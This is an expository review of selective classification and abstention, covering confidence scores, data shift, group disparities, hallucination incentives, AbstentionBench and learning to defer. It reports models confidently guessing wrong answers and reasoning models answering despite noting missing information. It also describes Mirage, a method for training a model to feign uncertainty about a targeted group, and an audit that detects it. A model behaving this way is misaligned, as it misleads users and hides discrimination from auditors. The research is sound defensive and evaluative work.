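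Each score here is a method's selective risk divided by the error rate from always guessing the most common category, which puts easy and hard tasks on one scale. On datasets with more than two categories, the averaged-softmax ensemble scored 0.117 at 70% coverage and a single network's softmax scored 0.127. On datasets with two categories, the ensemble scored 0.365 and the single network 0.363. Deep Gamblers, which trains the network with an extra "abstain" category, scored 0.564 on these two-category datasets.

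The averaged-softmax ensemble had the best average rank at every coverage, but at least seven other methods were always too close to it for the difference to be statistically significant. SelectiveNet fell significantly behind the leaders at least once. Pugnana and colleagues advised caution about claims that the newest methods are better. Their own comparison was limited to one network design per dataset and a single split into training and test data, and it did not include text.

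Later work mostly agrees. Rabanser and Papernot tested four scores with three network designs on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of five networks came closest to a perfect ranking. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of doubtful cases during training, helped slightly. *ShiftGuard* cites newer benchmarks where the result depended on both the classifier and the score. A developer can reasonably start with softmax, then check on their own labelled cases whether an ensemble improves the ranking enough to justify the extra computing.

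Rabanser and Papernot also asked why few selective classifiers achieve a perfect ranking, though some come close. They prove an upper limit on the shortfall that adds up several causes:

- ambiguous cases;
- a classifier too simple for the task;
- scores that put cases in the wrong order;
- chance variation in a limited set of test cases;
- imperfect training, and data that differ from the training data.

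The causes interact, so nobody can say exactly how much of a shortfall each one explains. For example, a larger network may reduce the errors and also improve their ranking.

The distinction still matters because a better score corrects only the order in which cases are ranked. In the example of 1,000 cases in four groups, the model already ranked cases by their exact chance of error, so only better evidence or a better classifier could lower its selective risk at 80% coverage.

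To find out whether the ranking of cases by confidence can be improved, a developer can train a second model to predict when the first will be right. If the second model's predictions are more accurate than the first model's confidence score, the score is missing useful information. Recalibrating the score rarely adds such information. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides all of a network's final outputs (logits) by the same constant. This never changes the ranking when there are two categories, and changes it only a little when there are more. Histogram binning can make the ranking worse because it gives many cases the same score, so the choice of which of them to withhold is left to chance.

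### When the data change after the threshold is set

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee assumes that later cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Pugnana and colleagues tested an extreme violation of this assumption by giving image classifiers pictures made of random pixels, for which they should have withheld every prediction. No method did so on all 20 image datasets. The best method, the entropy ensemble, answered 22% of the random pictures on average, and 46% with thresholds set for 99% coverage. On one dataset of tissue images, most methods answered nearly all of the random pictures.

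Rabanser and Papernot tested more realistic changes, including digitally corrupted photographs and cancer-detection images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The selective classifiers' rankings fell further short of perfect, and the gap grew as the changes became more severe.

A change can also leave a threshold with almost no effect. *VX-One* (2026) reports tests on network attacks in which the developers left one family of attack out of training at a time. In one dataset, the model's median top probability on the unseen attacks was at least 0.999 for five of the seven families. A fixed threshold withheld almost none of these attacks, and the model mostly classified them as harmless. Using the gap between the two highest probabilities did not help, because nearly all the model's scores were already at the maximum.

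In other cases, the ranking still holds but the threshold becomes outdated. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Google's Gemini answered questions about videos after the researchers had cut the number of frames to a third. Its more confident answers were still more accurate, but its confidence changed only modestly even though it had much less to go on. A developer with new labelled cases can correct an outdated threshold by raising it. A higher threshold would not have helped the network-attack model, because its confidence scores no longer separated correct predictions from wrong ones.

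Operators can monitor coverage without knowing the right answers, and a sudden rise in withheld cases would show that something had changed. Operators would have had no such warning in the network-attack example, because the model kept answering. To detect that kind of failure, someone has to check a sample of the cases the model answered. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) proposes a method for language models that uses new labelled batches as conditions change and aims to keep the selective risk below a fixed limit throughout.

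In theory, abstention suits changing data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises results showing that a method required to answer every case cannot guarantee its answers when the data change, unless it makes assumptions about the change. A method that may abstain can avoid this limit, but it has to recognise unfamiliar cases, and the tests above show that ordinary confidence scores often fail to do so.

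### When abstention helps some groups more than others

An average can hide a problem even when the data have not changed. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five datasets in which models tend to rely on misleading clues. One consists of chest X-rays that may show pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, including those not yet diagnosed.

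Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models withheld more cases. The group with the lowest accuracy often did not share in the improvement:

- In a language task, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another. As coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75%, while accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.
- In three datasets, including the X-rays, accuracy in the worst group rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
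- In a dataset of celebrity photographs, the model had to recognise blond hair, which is much more common among the women in the training pictures than among the men. The worst group, typically blond men, started below 50% accuracy, and its accuracy fell further as the model withheld more cases.

Jones and colleagues explain these patterns with the margin, which equals the model's confidence score when its answer is right and the negative of that score when it is wrong. Confidence starts at zero, where the model is undecided. With a threshold of 1, the model withholds every case with a margin between −1 and 1, leaving the right answers above 1 and the wrong answers below −1.

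Suppose the margins in each of three groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the groups differ only in their average margin:

| Average margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy at a threshold of 1 | Share of the group answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the last group, confident mistakes outnumber confident right answers, so withholding the doubtful cases lowers its accuracy. If this group is a tenth of the population and the first group is the rest, overall accuracy still rises from 80% to 91%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric curves that meet a mild condition on their shape, more abstention steadily raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily lowers it if it starts below.

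A group can also gain less than its fair share from abstention. Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spread its abstentions evenly across groups. The real models did substantially worse on the worst-performing group. Monte Carlo dropout produced similar patterns.

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. This made the groups' accuracies and margins much more alike, and abstention then improved accuracy for the worst group on every dataset. To use this method, developers must know which group each training example belongs to, and they often don't. Because Jones and colleagues chose datasets with known misleading clues, and strengthened the clue in the X-ray data, their results show how abstention can widen a gap between groups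 but not how often it does.

Equal accuracy on the answered cases would not spread abstentions equally either. In Pugnana and colleagues' comparison of 18 methods, on datasets where one category was rare, 11 methods at 70% coverage cut that category's share of the answered cases to less than half its share of the data.

### Abstaining on purpose

The models in Jones and colleagues' study were too confident about some groups, but a dishonest institution could also do harm by deliberately making a model too unsure about a group. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) imagine a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. Its model abstains on their applications, and the lender puts the applicants through slow, demanding reviews until they give up. Regulators see few rejections, and the lender can describe the delays as caution.

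Rabanser and colleagues built a training method, Mirage, that produces this behaviour. The model learns normally for most people, but for those in the targeted group it learns to spread its probability almost evenly while still slightly favouring the right answer. With two categories, for example, the training target might be 0.55 for the right answer and 0.45 for the wrong one. The model still predicts correctly that an applicant would repay, so an audit of its accuracy would find nothing wrong, but 0.55 is too low to pass a typical threshold.

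Checking the model's calibration can expose the manipulation. If the model is right about 95% of the applicants to whom it gives a confidence of 0.55, its stated confidence is far too low. In the proposed audit, an outside auditor runs the model on labelled reference cases and checks whether the gap between confidence and accuracy exceeds a set tolerance. A dishonest lender might invent better scores for the auditor, so the audit uses a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic technique lets the lender prove that the scores came from the deployed model without revealing how the model works. Rabanser and colleagues report that the audit detected the manipulation effectively in their experiments.

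The reference cases have to include the people the lender is targeting, so an auditor who does not know whom to look for may miss them. Poor calibration can also be unintentional. The audit covers only the decision to abstain. A lender that has a well-calibrated model and has not manipulated it could still give a slow and hostile review to applicants whose predictions are withheld, and testing the model's scores would not reveal this.

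### The accuracy a recipient would need

Labelled datasets include the right answers for the withheld cases, so researchers can calculate how accurate a recipient would have to be to do better than the model on them. Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 network was wrong on 6.46% of all images. With a target error rate of 1% on the images it answered, it withheld 21.4% of the images and would have been right on about 73% of those, so a recipient would have to be right on more than 73% to do better. With a 5% target, it withheld only 4% of the images and would have been right on about 56% of them. The stricter target reduces the errors that get through, but the recipient gets about five times as many cases and has to be more accurate on them to do better than the network.

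The dataset does not record how people would do on the withheld pictures, though most could probably beat 73% at telling cats from trucks. Rabanser and Papernot provide some indirect evidence from versions of the CIFAR datasets that several people had labelled. At a given coverage, the models were less accurate on the images that the labellers disagreed about most, which is another sign that people and models find some of the same cases hard. To measure a recipient's accuracy on the withheld cases, researchers need people's own decisions on those cases.

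## Tests in question answering: when a language model should say it does not know

Selective question answering is selective classification applied to questions. The system abstains when its confidence score is below the threshold, usually by giving some version of "I don't know". An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of categories, so its highest softmax value is a ready-made confidence score. A chatbot instead writes its answers, can word each one in many ways, and is sometimes asked questions that have no right answer.

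Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, give examples of questions without an answer. "How many eggs do tigers lay?" has a false premise. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state. The winner of the 2030 World Cup is not yet known. An expert could not answer these questions as they stand either, so passing them on would not help. The model can be more useful by correcting the premise or asking what the person meant.

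Other questions have a known answer that a particular model would get wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Many people, including Kalai, could have given the right one. A recipient can do better than the model on questions like this, so comparing their error rates on the withheld cases is useful here, as it is for images.

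### A test that mixed familiar and unfamiliar questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested what happens when users ask questions unlike those in the training data. Their model, a version of Google's early language model BERT, answered questions about a passage by picking out words from it. It was trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Half of the 8,000 test questions came from SQuAD, and the other half came from one of five other datasets, with material such as news articles and trivia. The model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions but only 18% to 48% of the questions from the other datasets. Even so, abstaining on every unfamiliar question would have discarded too many right answers.

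The softmax score failed because the same score corresponded to different accuracy on the two kinds of question. At a score of 0.6, about 80% of the answers to SQuAD questions were right, compared with about 45% of the answers to unfamiliar ones. With a single threshold for both, the system answered too many unfamiliar questions. When all the test questions came from one source, the softmax score did about as well as the method that Kamath and colleagues proposed.

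Their method adds a second, much simpler model, called a calibrator, to predict whether the first model's answer is right. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions not used to train the first model and 1,600 questions from another dataset. For each question, the calibrator received seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest softmax values. They used its estimate of the chance that the answer was right as the confidence score. The unfamiliar test questions always came from a dataset not used to train either model, since developers cannot collect samples of everything users will ask.

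| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Softmax, with the extra dataset added to the first model's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the extra dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Averaging several runs with dropout gave slightly higher coverage than the calibrator at 80% accuracy, 57.5%, but needed 30 runs for each question.

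The better score also made the recipient's task easier, because the recipient got fewer questions and had a lower accuracy to beat. The model was right on about 60% of the mixed questions overall. When the softmax score was used to reach 80% accuracy on the questions the model answered, it withheld answers to 52% of the mixed questions and would have been right on about 41% of those. With the best calibrator in the table, it withheld 44% and would have been right on about 34%.

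Some of this improvement may not carry over to real users. Passage lengths differed greatly between the datasets, so the calibrator could use them as a clue to where a question came from. Without passage length, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. The marking was also too strict. Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 confident "errors" on trivia questions and judged that 62% were acceptable answers, rejected because the dataset listed different wording. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also warns that an answer from a newer model may be correct even if it fails an exact match.

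Recognising a question that has no answer is a different problem, as the same experiments show. Kamath and colleagues took a later version of SQuAD, in which the passage does not answer some of the questions, and classed every question with a confidence score below a threshold as unanswerable. The calibrator scored 54.0% and softmax 53.1%, barely better than the 48.9% a system could get by always giving the most common response. Training the first model on unanswerable questions also hardly improved its ranking of right and wrong answers. The unanswerable questions in this dataset look much like the others, so a system cannot identify them by looking for unfamiliar questions.

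### Confidence scores for written answers

BERT chose its answer from the passage, so the softmax function could compare all the candidates directly. A chatbot generates its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the result depends on the wording. Suppose the model would write "Paris" with a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" with 0.2. These add up to 0.9 for Paris, but no single wording has more than 0.4. Companies that sell access to a model may also not disclose its token probabilities. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* that thresholds based on these probabilities are brittle when the questions change.

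Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, regardless of wording. The system puts the same question to the model several times and groups the answers by meaning. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the groups. The entropy is about 0.33 if nine out of ten answers mean Paris and one means Lyon, and about 2.30 if all ten name different cities. The system abstains if the entropy is above a threshold.

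Sampling works well against arbitrary errors, such as the three birthdays, but it misses an error that the model makes every time. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 questions from FaithEval, a benchmark in which the accompanying passages do not properly support an answer. A method that checked for agreement among samples abstained on only 16.4% of the questions. If the model memorised an answer in training, it may give that answer in every sample, regardless of the passage.

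Nguyen and colleagues' own method replaces the names in the question and the passage with invented ones. If a passage names a company's chief executive, for example, the method renames both the company and the executive. If the model relies on the passage, it will answer with the executive's new name, which the method can translate back and compare with the original answer. If the model relies on memory, it probably won't give the new name. The method tries three sets of names and abstains unless the answers match in at least two.

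The table shows their results for GPT-5.1. The model should always abstain on FaithEval, but it should normally answer on HotpotQA, which provides passages that support an answer.

| Method | Abstained on FaithEval | Abstained on HotpotQA | Accuracy on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 5.1% | 0.1% | 93.2% |
| Prompt that encourages abstention | 38.7% | 2.0% | 91.4% |
| Agreement among samples | 16.4% | 1.1% | 92.8% |
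| Choosing tokens so as to abstain when evidence is weak | 37.6% | 1.7% | 91.8% |
| Estimating risk by altering the passages | 48.6% | 27.2% | 69.9% |
| Scoring whether the passages are sufficient | 70.7% | 14.3% | 78.2% |
| Replacing names | 70.1% | 0.3% | 93.9% |

A model that abstained on everything would score 100% in the first column, so the HotpotQA figures are needed to measure over-abstention, which is withholding answers to questions the model could have answered. The method that estimated risk by altering the passages abstained on 27.2% of the HotpotQA questions, and accuracy fell by 23.3 percentage points. If abstaining was the method's only effect, about 86% of the withheld answers were right, and a recipient would have to be more accurate than that to justify withholding them.

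Replacing names did well on both benchmarks, though Nguyen and colleagues designed the method themselves and say it suits questions about identifiable people, places and organisations. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark where some claims lack enough evidence, the token-choosing method was slightly more accurate than replacing names (66.9% against 65.5%). The prompt that encourages abstention led GPT-5.1 to abstain on 84% of the FEVER claims and cut its accuracy from 62.6% to 40.0%.

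A developer can also ask the model how confident it is and withhold answers below a chosen percentage. The prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) asks for the model's confidence and describes the rewards for answering and abstaining. This approach works with any chatbot because it needs only text and leaves the model unchanged. But a stated percentage is useful only if it reflects how often the model is right, and the usual tests of language models give developers little reason to ensure that it does.

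### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. The model can learn spelling and grammar from their patterns, but a birthday follows no pattern, so the model can learn it only from a text that mentions it. Kalai and colleagues show, in a simplified setting, that the error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should be wrong on at least a fifth of the birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

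The proof uses the model as a classifier that labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above a certain value. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated and false statements far outnumber true ones, its error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. For a birthday missing from the training text, no classifier can do better than chance on an equal mix of true and false dates, so its error rate is at least one half. Twice that is 1, so almost any date the model writes will be wrong.

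Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore has an expected score of *p*, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where another language model marks answers on a scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains false statements.

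They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. The expected score of an answer is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above 0 when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*, and subtracting the common term *pt* leaves *p* > *t*. So answering pays only when the chance of being right is above the stated threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 gives 3 and 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle one, which is a slip.)

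Giving *t* points for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 − *t* points and an error loses 1, so this is Chow's rule with *d* equal to 1 − *t*. Exams with negative marking use the same principle. Kalai and colleagues' addition is to state the rule in the question and to do so in the main benchmarks, whose scores influence which models developers build and release. They doubt that one more specialised test of false answers would have much effect against the hundreds that reward guessing.

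### What penalties do to the scores

SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, records right answers, wrong answers and questions not attempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses it to compare two of the company's models. The scores in the last three rows come from applying the penalties to the percentages published in that paper.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
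|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Accuracy on the questions answered | 46% | 24% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would beat both. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer more than half the questions, and most of the answers it did give were still wrong.

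Neither model in that comparison had been told about a penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, stated the penalty rule in the prompt and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough for any of the four to avoid negative scores at the thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given at the first threshold were right, and fewer than 90% at the second.

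Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on the four models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. Under ordinary grading this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to climb an accuracy leaderboard would have rejected it. With the rule stated, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. When there was no penalty, abstaining made no sense, so the model chose the better of its two answers.

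Newer models still differ widely in how often they answer wrongly instead of abstaining. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, the rest being mostly abstentions. The website Live in the Future gives rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's published accuracy is 57%. If both of its figures are correct, it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%, which is 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. The website gives 1.51 because it treats the hallucination rate as a share of all questions, but right and wrong answers would then add up to 143%. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that a model can get most questions right and still rarely abstain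 on the others.

### Objections to the scoring rule

Someone still has to choose the penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would match the real harm of an error, which depends on the subject and the user. They accept thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the question states them. They also call the choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", because a reply can hedge, omit a doubtful detail or ask for clarification.

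*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial products that look up documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile at a confidence of 80% or more, but it gives the products only the question and does not mention the penalty. It therefore measures how the products behave as sold, which is closer to ordinary use, since people rarely state a penalty when they ask a chatbot something. Kalai and colleagues would answer that no single model can be best at every hidden penalty, so the result depends partly on whether a developer guessed the one the test uses.

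It is unknown how much false answers would decline if the leaderboards used a different grading system. The mathematics proves that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, and the experiment with four models shows that such grading can make a useful remedy look bad, but neither compares models that developers trained and selected under different systems. Better incentives would do little for a model that fails to notice what is wrong with a question.

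### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested that ability with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones for comparison. They grouped the reasons for abstaining into six types:

- **Answer unknown:** nobody has an agreed answer, and further details would not help.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue.
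- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training data ended.
- **Subjective:** the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- **Underspecified context:** the problem or passage lacks a necessary fact.
- **Underspecified intent:** it is unclear what the asker wants to know.

Three of the datasets contain mathematics and science problems made unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. A problem about Anna, who has five apples and buys three more, would become just "How many apples does Anna have?" A small language model judged whether each reply counted as an abstention, and agreed with human markers on 88% of a sample.

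The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. Results ranged from near-perfect abstention on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on MediQ, a medical dataset with missing information. Increasing Llama's size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on abstention on average. Greater accuracy did not reliably help either. Models that were better at the original school mathematics problems abstained more often on the damaged versions, but more accurate models abstained less often on questions with outdated answers.

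Training models to reason, by writing out a long chain of steps before they answer, made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average, including in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented facts missing from the question. Sometimes they wrote in their working that the problem lacked information, then gave a definite answer anyway. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but usually worsened abstention.

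The reward used in training may be part of the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the Tülu 3 models, which were released at successive stages of training, and found that the last stage reduced abstention. That stage rewards answers that a program can verify as correct. In principle, developers can reward abstention instead, by using a penalty rule like Kalai and colleagues' as the training reward. The model then learns a threshold along with its answers, although *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* attributes most of the gain to the answers rather than the threshold.

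Reasoning does not always reduce abstention. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* compared early models and found that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All SimpleQA questions have answers, and OpenAI suggests that the extra steps may help a model recognise when it can't recall one. A mathematics problem with missing information is different, because a model trained to reach a solution can assume a value and continue. Yet o4-mini, a later reasoning model, abstained on only 1% of SimpleQA, so the kind of question can't fully explain why reasoning reduces abstention in some tests and not in others.

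Reasoning models can produce phrases of doubt and still go on to answer. Xie, Wang and colleagues try to use these phrases to decide when to stop a model. They compiled 102 of them, such as "impossible to determine", that appear more often when a problem lacks information. Their program counts the phrases while the model is reasoning and stops it if their frequency exceeds a threshold, which the program sets using only solvable problems. For example, with 199 such problems and a 5% limit on false alarms, it records the highest frequency reached in each problem, sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes the 190th as the threshold. The model then has at most a 5% chance of being stopped by mistake on a new solvable problem of the same kind. Developers don't have to predict what will be wrong with users' questions, but the guarantee may fail if users' solvable questions differ from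 those used to set the threshold.

### When the model can search

A search engine can supply facts that a model lacks, but it can also make the model less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained fell from roughly 54% to 48%.

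Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from abstaining on most of the unanswerable questions to abstaining on 27.5% of them. The abstention rate for the other eight fell by only about 2.5 percentage points on average, and one improved slightly. Their accuracy on answerable questions rose by more than 12 points. For most of these models, search helped much more than it harmed, but with or without it, the nine models abstained on fewer than 30% of the questions with missing information.

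The models abstained more when the search results included text indicating that the question had no answer. If a search instead returns only pages about the country of Georgia, the model can answer confidently and has no sign that the asker might have meant the state. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues also tested o4-mini at different levels of reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort raised its accuracy on answerable questions from 74.1% to 74.6% and lowered its abstention on unanswerable ones from 46.6% to 45.4%. That decline amounts to about seven questions, so it is weak evidence that more reasoning does harm.

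### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for abstention in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between reading a question and writing a reply. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of nearly identical questions. In one pair, the first question asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, which is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and the second asks about the 2006 film. Other pairs contrast a real novel with an invented one, or a harmless request with a harmful one. The researchers call the average difference in activations between the two halves of the pairs an abstention direction.

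Adding this direction to the activations in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made it abstain more, and subtracting it made it abstain less. A direction computed from one kind of pair also affected abstention on the other kinds. The model therefore seems to use partly the same mechanism to abstain when a question is ambiguous, when it lacks the knowledge to answer and when a request is harmful, even though these kinds of abstention serve different purposes. A developer who strengthens one kind might unintentionally strengthen another.

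Adding the direction in some layers also increased over-abstention, making the model withhold answers to clear, harmless questions. Larger models may work differently.

### When the asker has nobody else to ask

Most of these tests count an abstention as a success or give it a score of 0, and do not follow what happens next. When a model abstains on an X-ray, a hospital can pass the image to a radiologist, but someone asking a chatbot a question at home often has no expert to turn to and is left to answer it themselves. They asked because they did not know the answer, so even a model with modest accuracy may do better than they would alone.

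Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a person whose dog has been prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram of body weight. The owner asks how much to give the dog but doesn't state its weight. The model could reply "I don't know", or it could tell the owner to multiply the dog's weight in kilograms by five. AbstentionBench counts both replies as abstentions, because its definition includes partial answers and remarks about what is missing. The second reply lets the owner work out the dose, while the first may leave the dog untreated.

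The scoring rule can include this difference. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the asker and a wrong one −3, and let *v* be the value of whatever happens after the model abstains. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, answering is better when *p* − 3(1 − *p*) is greater than *v*, or when *p* is above (3 + *v*)/4. The benchmarks set *v* to 0, which gives a threshold of 0.75. If the asker can ring a pharmacist who will almost certainly know, *v* might be 0.8 and the threshold 0.95. If there is nobody to ring and delay does harm, *v* might be −1 and the threshold 0.5. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would be worth giving to the second person but not the first, provided that the penalty of 3 already covers the harm of being misled. Benchmark questions have no real asker, so they can't be used to estimate *v*.

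## Simulations that add recorded human decisions: learning to defer

Some datasets contain a person's decision on each case as well as the right answer. For old X-rays, for example, a researcher may have both the radiologist's original diagnosis and the result of a later biopsy. With these records, the researcher can simulate how accurate the model and the person would be as a team. The researcher can also better choose which cases the model should withhold, because the cases where a model is least confident are not always the ones where a person would do better.

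Suppose half of all cases are type A, on which the model is right 70% of the time and the person 60%. The other half are type B, on which the model is right 80% of the time and the person 95%. The model is perfectly calibrated, so its confidence score is 0.7 on every type A case and 0.8 on every type B case. If the threshold is anywhere between 0.7 and 0.8, the system withholds its predictions on type A cases.

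| Policy | Coverage | Selective risk | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers everything | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| The person decides everything | 0% | – | 77.5% |
| Withhold type A (lower confidence) | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| Defer type B (higher confidence) | 50% | 30% | 82.5% |

The team does worse than either the model or the person alone when the less confident cases (type A) are deferred, and better than both when the more confident ones (type B) are deferred instead. Choosing between these policies by selective risk would give the wrong one, because both have the same coverage and deferring type A leaves fewer errors among the answered cases. The confidence score ranks the model's own errors as intended, but it contains no information about the person, whose accuracy is below break-even on type A and well above it on type B.

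### The learning-to-defer objective

Madras and colleagues argued that ordinary rejection has this blind spot because developers optimise the model in isolation and ignore the decision-maker downstream. They proposed training the model on the losses of the whole system instead. Each training case contributes the model's loss if the model answers and the recipient's loss if it defers. When every error counts equally, the quantity to minimise is the average over all cases of

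(1 − *s*) × [model wrong] + *s* × [recipient wrong],

where *s* is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it answers, and each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

The best rule follows in two lines. For a given case, let *p* be the model's chance of being right and *q* the recipient's. The expected error is (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*) + *s*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to

(1 − *p*) − *s*(*q* − *p*).

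Only the second part depends on the decision to defer, and deferring lowers the total exactly when *q* is greater than *p*. The system should therefore defer a case when the recipient is more likely than the model to get it right. If *q* were the same for every case, this would be Chow's rule with a constant penalty of 1 − *q* for deferring. If a deferral also takes time worth a fraction *k* of an error, the system should defer only when *q* − *p* is greater than *k*.

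The person who receives the case often has information that the system lacks, perhaps from talking to the patient. The system can apply the rule without that information, because the rule requires only an estimate of how often people are right on cases with similar inputs.

Under the ideal rule, team accuracy is the average across cases of the larger of *p* and *q*, so it is never lower than the accuracy of the model or the recipient alone. This guarantee depends on knowing both numbers and on *q* staying the same when the recipient learns that the model has deferred.

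Madras and colleagues had difficulty obtaining real decisions, so they trained neural networks to simulate the decision-maker and gave them an extra fact about each case. In a dataset of criminal defendants, that fact was whether the person later reoffended violently, which no judge could have known in advance. In one test, they reversed 30% of the simulated decisions about younger defendants, which made the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model. The system that learned to defer sent the decision-maker more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. The best versions were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone. The method can evidently find a weakness that researchers have planted, though real people's weaknesses may be less regular.

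### Turning the objective into something a network can learn

A neural network learns by making small adjustments that reduce a smoothly changing loss. A count of errors stays the same while the network's outputs shift slightly, then jumps when an answer flips or the system starts deferring a case, so the network can't learn from it this way. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduces a smooth substitute that leads to the same rule as minimizing the error count.

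They added a "defer" output to an ordinary classifier, alongside its categories. Softmax gives each option a share, and the system chooses the option with the largest share. For each training case, the loss is −ln of the share given to the true category. If the recipient was right on that case, the loss also includes −ln of the share given to "defer". A larger share for "defer" can therefore reduce the loss only on cases that the recipient decided correctly.

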